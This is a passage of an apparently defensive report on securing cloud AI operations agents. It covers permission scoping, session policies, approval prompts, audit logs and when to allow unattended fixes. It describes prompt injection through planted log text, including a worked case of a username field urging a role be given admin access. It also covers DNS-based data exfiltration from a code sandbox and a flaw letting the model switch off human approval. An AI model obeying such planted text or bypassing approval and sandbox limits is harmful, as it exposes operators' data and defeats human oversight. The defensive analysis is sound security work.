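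Operators can also restrict the agent to particular accounts and resources. AWS groups accounts and connections into agent spaces, each with its own permissions, and Microsoft grants access by resource group. Google limits each investigation to a single project or application, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations*. If a company puts its online shop and its payroll system in separate spaces, text planted in the shop's logs cannot make the shop's agent read payroll data. But an agent that can see only the shop will not find the cause of a shop fault if it lies in a shared network, and each account the operator adds to help the agent also increases what an attacker could reach.

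AWS combines a broad role with narrow, temporary credentials. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes how this works for directed actions:

1. The operator registers an action role, which sets the most that the agent could ever do.
2. The agent proposes a change, and a person approves it.
3. AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy, a second set of rules that covers only the approved operation and resources.
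4. The request succeeds only if both the role and the session policy allow it.

If an engineer approves a new route in one routing table, the credentials for that change can't resize a server or open a storage area, even if the role permits nearly everything. They would also be of little use to a thief. Their narrow scope protects against planted text more than their short lifetime does, because the harmful request would come during the session. Neither property helps if the engineer approves a harmful route.

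The action role is also separate from the role that the agent uses to investigate, so a model can read hostile log text without holding credentials for changes. This separation protects less if the investigator's report becomes the instructions for whatever makes the change. AWS describes a workflow in which the mitigation plan from DevOps Agent becomes a prompt for Kiro CLI, a coding agent that edits the company's code and proposes the change in a pull request. A developer reviews the pull request before deployment, but by then Kiro has already run with shell access on a prompt that may repeat hostile log text. The build system that hosts Kiro therefore needs its own narrow permissions.

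A fixed policy outside the model can sort actions by risk before any of them run. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, each tool is set so that the agent can use it freely, must ask for approval each time, or cannot see it at all. By default, reading needs no approval, but writing and deleting require it.

AWS also blocks some actions even if a user approves them. According to Takayama, the agent will not delete resources, alter permissions boundaries (caps on what a role may ever do), or hand a role to another service, which could give the agent more power indirectly. It can take only the actions on a list that AWS maintains. When Takayama broke a test database's connection by deleting a firewall rule, the agent correctly proposed restoring the rule, but AWS blocked the repair because that operation was not on the list. The restriction is still sensible, since the same operation could expose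 a database to the internet.

Sorting actions by name is simple but can misrepresent their risk. An article on DZone, a site for software practitioners, describes a policy that scores each action by the damage it could do. Reading scores 0.1, changes such as a restart or update score 0.4, and deletions score 0.9. Low-scoring actions run automatically, high-scoring ones need a person's approval, and a set of rules decides the rest. Under this policy, fetching a stored password could score the same as listing servers, and an update that gives a role administrative access could score the same as a restart. A better policy would also consider which resource the action affects.

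### How data can leave a read-only assistant

An assistant with read-only access can still see confidential information. Logs can contain customers' names and email addresses, and settings sometimes include passwords. AWS says that its agent does not filter personal information from its summaries and advises customers to redact it before storing logs. Since 5 August 2026, operators have been able to let the agent use any action in AWS's general read-only policy, as well as the permission to decrypt data. Both count as reading, but decryption could expose the contents of files that a thief could not otherwise read.

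An attacker who makes the assistant collect such data still needs a way to receive it. A link in the assistant's answer can carry data in its address, so it helped that Google removed clickable links after Tenable's report. Code that the assistant runs can also send data out, even from an environment with no ordinary internet access.

The domain name system (DNS) provides one such route. Before a program contacts a website, it uses DNS to turn the site's name into a network address. The query normally reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. If an attacker owns the name, any data the program includes in the name can reach the attacker, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

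BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups could leave the Sandbox mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, an AWS product that runs code for AI agents. AWS had described this mode as having no external access. In a demonstration, researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, planted instructions in a data file, took control of the interpreter through DNS, and extracted test files containing invented customer records and keys. An attacker would first have to get code to run in the interpreter, for example by planting instructions as the researchers did.

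The interpreter could read those files because its role allowed it. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit granted access to every storage area, database table and stored secret in the account. If the role had covered only one harmless folder, the same gap in the interpreter's network would have exposed much less.

AWS took more than seven months to close the gap. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but later withdrew it. In December, AWS said it would change the description of Sandbox mode instead. In a public statement that BeyondTrust reproduces, AWS said that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach Amazon's storage service. It pointed customers who wanted complete isolation to another mode, which takes more work to configure. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March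 2026, and AWS blocked the method on 15 April.

DevOps Agent has a different, optional sandbox, which AWS introduced in July 2026. By default, code in the sandbox can contact only AWS's own services. AWS routes the sandbox's commands to those services through a read-only proxy. These restrictions are sensible, but the AgentCore case is a good reason for operators to test such a sandbox themselves, including its DNS lookups, before relying on a description of it.

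A list of permitted destinations can also fail if the attacker has an account at one of them, as with the outside GitHub account in the Mandiant test. Google Cloud's principal access boundaries can restrict an identity to resources owned by its own organisation, which would block a transfer to an outsider's storage area in the same cloud.

An agent can also leak data through the messages it sends. In Azure SRE Agent, Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure resources. The agent can send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. If the operator connects an email tool, an agent in Review mode may therefore be able to email out what it has read, even though it needs approval to restart a server. Microsoft provides separate controls for these tools, but the operator has to set them up.

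### One planted request to widen a role

Suppose a visitor to an online shop writes in the username field that checkout is failing because the web server's role cannot read a storage area, and recommends giving that role full administrative access. One text in Shah's benchmark contained a similar claim. The login fails, and the result depends on which assistant reads the record of it.

A summariser may repeat the claim and the recommendation, but it cannot change the role. The attack succeeds only if an engineer believes the answer and makes the change with their own permissions.

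A read-only investigator can check the claim by looking up the role's permissions and searching for requests that the storage area refused. Finding no refused requests would be good evidence against the claim. If the investigator doesn't check, or accepts the claim anyway, it may recommend the change, and its report could include true details about the role that make the advice more convincing. If it tried to make the change itself, the provider's permission check would block it.

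If Azure SRE Agent lacks permission to widen a role, the attempt may still continue, because Microsoft lets the agent ask to borrow an administrator's permissions. An administrator is then prompted to approve the request, and the protection depends on that person noticing that it is wrong.

An unrestricted remediation agent can make the change as soon as it accepts the false explanation. The provider grants the request because it is valid and comes from an identity with the right to alter roles, as in Hardy's account of the confused deputy. Every program on the web server that uses the role now has administrative access to the account. To use that access, the attacker would still need another flaw, such as one that lets outsiders run commands on the server. Such a flaw might have exposed one storage area before the change, but it could now let the attacker copy or delete everything in the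 account.

AWS's ready-made policy for directed actions, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), would prevent this change even if an engineer approved it. The policy allows nearly every action in an account but excludes the services that manage identities and roles. An operator could write a broader policy that includes those services, and whether the change could be made would then depend on AWS's list of supported actions.

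But the exclusion does not cover every way to widen access. In AWS, a storage area can have its own access rules, which belong to the storage service, not the identity service. The policy's ceiling would therefore not block a planted request to relax those rules. AWS's list of supported actions might still block it, but an operator who wants a dependable limit should also exclude such operations from the role.

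### What a reviewer sees

Human approval is the last check when the agent's permissions allow a harmful change. Its value depends on whether the reviewer can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Microsoft's example approval prompt contains a diagnosis that an application is slow because of high memory use, a proposed restart, a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and buttons to approve or deny. A reviewer can use this information to judge whether a restart is safe, but the prompt does not show which records led to the diagnosis or whether an outsider could have written them.

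GitLab's approval card shows the tool's name and a description of what it will do. A misled model could describe a dangerous command in harmless terms. It would be safer for ordinary software to build the card from the command itself, showing the exact resource and the setting before and after the change.

Reviewers also need to see the evidence for a proposed change. Google's investigations link each observation to its source data, so an engineer can check it. An example in another DZone article lists when errors rose, when the last deployment happened and which setting changed, then offers a code change that restores the old value. A visitor could cause some of those errors but could not fake the deployment. If the only support for a repair is a sentence in a username, labeling that field as visitor-written would make the weakness obvious.

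The software must also prevent the model from bypassing the approval step. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a flaw in a toolkit for building agents. The model could set the option that turned off human approval, so planted text could cause commands to run without approval.

The three providers' guides to these features do not report how often reviewers approve proposals or how many harmful ones they catch. The closest evidence is the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It suggests that reviewers will check less when checking takes extra effort, but it gives no error rate for engineers approving repairs.

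The share of bad proposals that reviewers reject is a useful measure of how well human approval works. A high approval rate doesn't show this. Suppose a team receives 200 proposals in a month and one is malicious. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.5% of the time and still lets the attack through. A company could measure the rejection rate for bad proposals by occasionally inserting a fake one that does nothing if approved.

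The same problem affects Microsoft's advice to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switch the types that reviewers consistently approve to Autonomous mode, where the agent acts without approval. Suppose reviewers approve 60 restarts in that time and all are correct. If future restarts are like those 60, the true share of bad ones is probably below 5%. The trial is good evidence of how the agent handles ordinary faults but weak evidence of how it handles planted ones, because an attacker can wait until the trial ends or imitate a type of incident that the agent now handles alone.

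In Azure SRE Agent, only users with the agent's Administrator role can approve changes. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, a manager approves a plan that the agent drafted but could not execute. Restricting approval to a few people gives an attacker fewer people to mislead, but repairs must wait until one of them is available.

### Records and reversals

A company that suspects an attack needs to know what the agent read, what it did and who approved it. AWS splits this information between two records. The agent's journal contains its reasoning and actions, and AWS says the agent cannot alter existing entries. CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records requests made to the agent and who approved each directed action. An investigator needs both because CloudTrail can show that an engineer approved a new route, but not which log line led the agent to propose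 it.

Google Cloud records changes made through chat under the user's identity. This correctly shows who consented, but if planted text led to the change, an investigator who doesn't have the conversation could think it was the engineer's idea. Google labels the results of background work "System generated", which makes the agent's role clearer.

If the agent cannot edit the record of its actions, planted text cannot make it hide those actions by changing the record. The record can still contain false statements, because a model that accepted a false diagnosis will present it as fact in its journal entry. The commands it ran and the data it received are better evidence than its explanation of them. The agent should also have no control over the systems that would reveal an attack, but by default even a Reader-level agent in Azure SRE Agent can close alerts.

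Companies that keep their infrastructure settings in a code repository can reverse many bad changes. In the workflow with Kiro, the repair is an edit to a file, so an engineer can restore the earlier version from the repository. AWS also doesn't let the agent delete resources, which prevents some of the changes that are hardest to undo.

Reversing a change does not always undo the harm it caused. If a role has administrative access for ten minutes, an attacker may copy files or create a new account in that time, and restoring the role's old permissions will not remove the copies or the account. An approval policy should therefore treat a change that exposes data as irreversible, like a deletion, even if the setting itself takes only a second to restore.

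The agent's memory may also need correcting. In June 2026, AWS turned on a feature that lets DevOps Agent remember recurring causes of a particular alarm. A false diagnosis stored there could influence later investigations even after the original log line has expired. Operators can view the stored memories, and a review after an attack should include them.

### The case for letting an agent act alone

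Operators have good reasons to want repairs without approval. Faults happen at night, many have the same simple fix every time, and customers may be without a service until an engineer wakes up and reads the approval request. Frequent requests also use up reviewers' attention, so automating the harmless ones could improve decisions on the rest. In its approach to agent security, Google considers neither fixed restrictions nor a model's own judgement sufficient alone, because fixed restrictions lack context and can block useful work, while the model's judgement can be manipulated.

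AWS's published examples suggest large time savings, mostly before anyone has to approve a change. AWS reports that in one demonstration, DevOps Agent diagnosed a database problem in four minutes and posted its recommendations to the engineers' chat. In a customer story, AWS says the company Property Finder now gets from an alert to a proposed code change in 14 minutes, whereas detection alone used to take two to three days. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product. Neither includes an unattended change to a live system, so a company could require approval for repairs and still save most of this time.

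Letting an assistant act without approval saves the time spent waiting for a reviewer. Operators can weigh that benefit against the risk for each type of action. Let D be the harm from the delay, H the harm from a bad change, and p the chance that a proposed change is bad and a reviewer would have stopped it. Approval is worth the wait when p × H is greater than D.

Suppose that waiting 15 minutes for an engineer costs a shop $15,000 in lost sales. If an unnecessary restart would cost $1,000, approval is never worth the wait, however often the agent is wrong. If a wrongly widened role could cost $5 million, approval is worth the wait whenever the chance of error is above 0.3%. The same company could therefore sensibly let an agent restart web servers without approval but require approval for every change to a role. This comparison is less reliable when an attacker can raise the chance of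 error, so actions that could cause very large losses should need approval even if the agent's past proposals were nearly always correct.

Even harmless actions need a limit on repetition. An outsider who learns that a burst of errors makes the agent restart a server could keep causing errors until the repeated restarts take the shop offline. A fixed rule could allow two restarts an hour and call an engineer for the third. The trigger for a restart should also be a measurement that visitors can't easily influence, such as the server failing its own health check, not an explanation the model found in a log.
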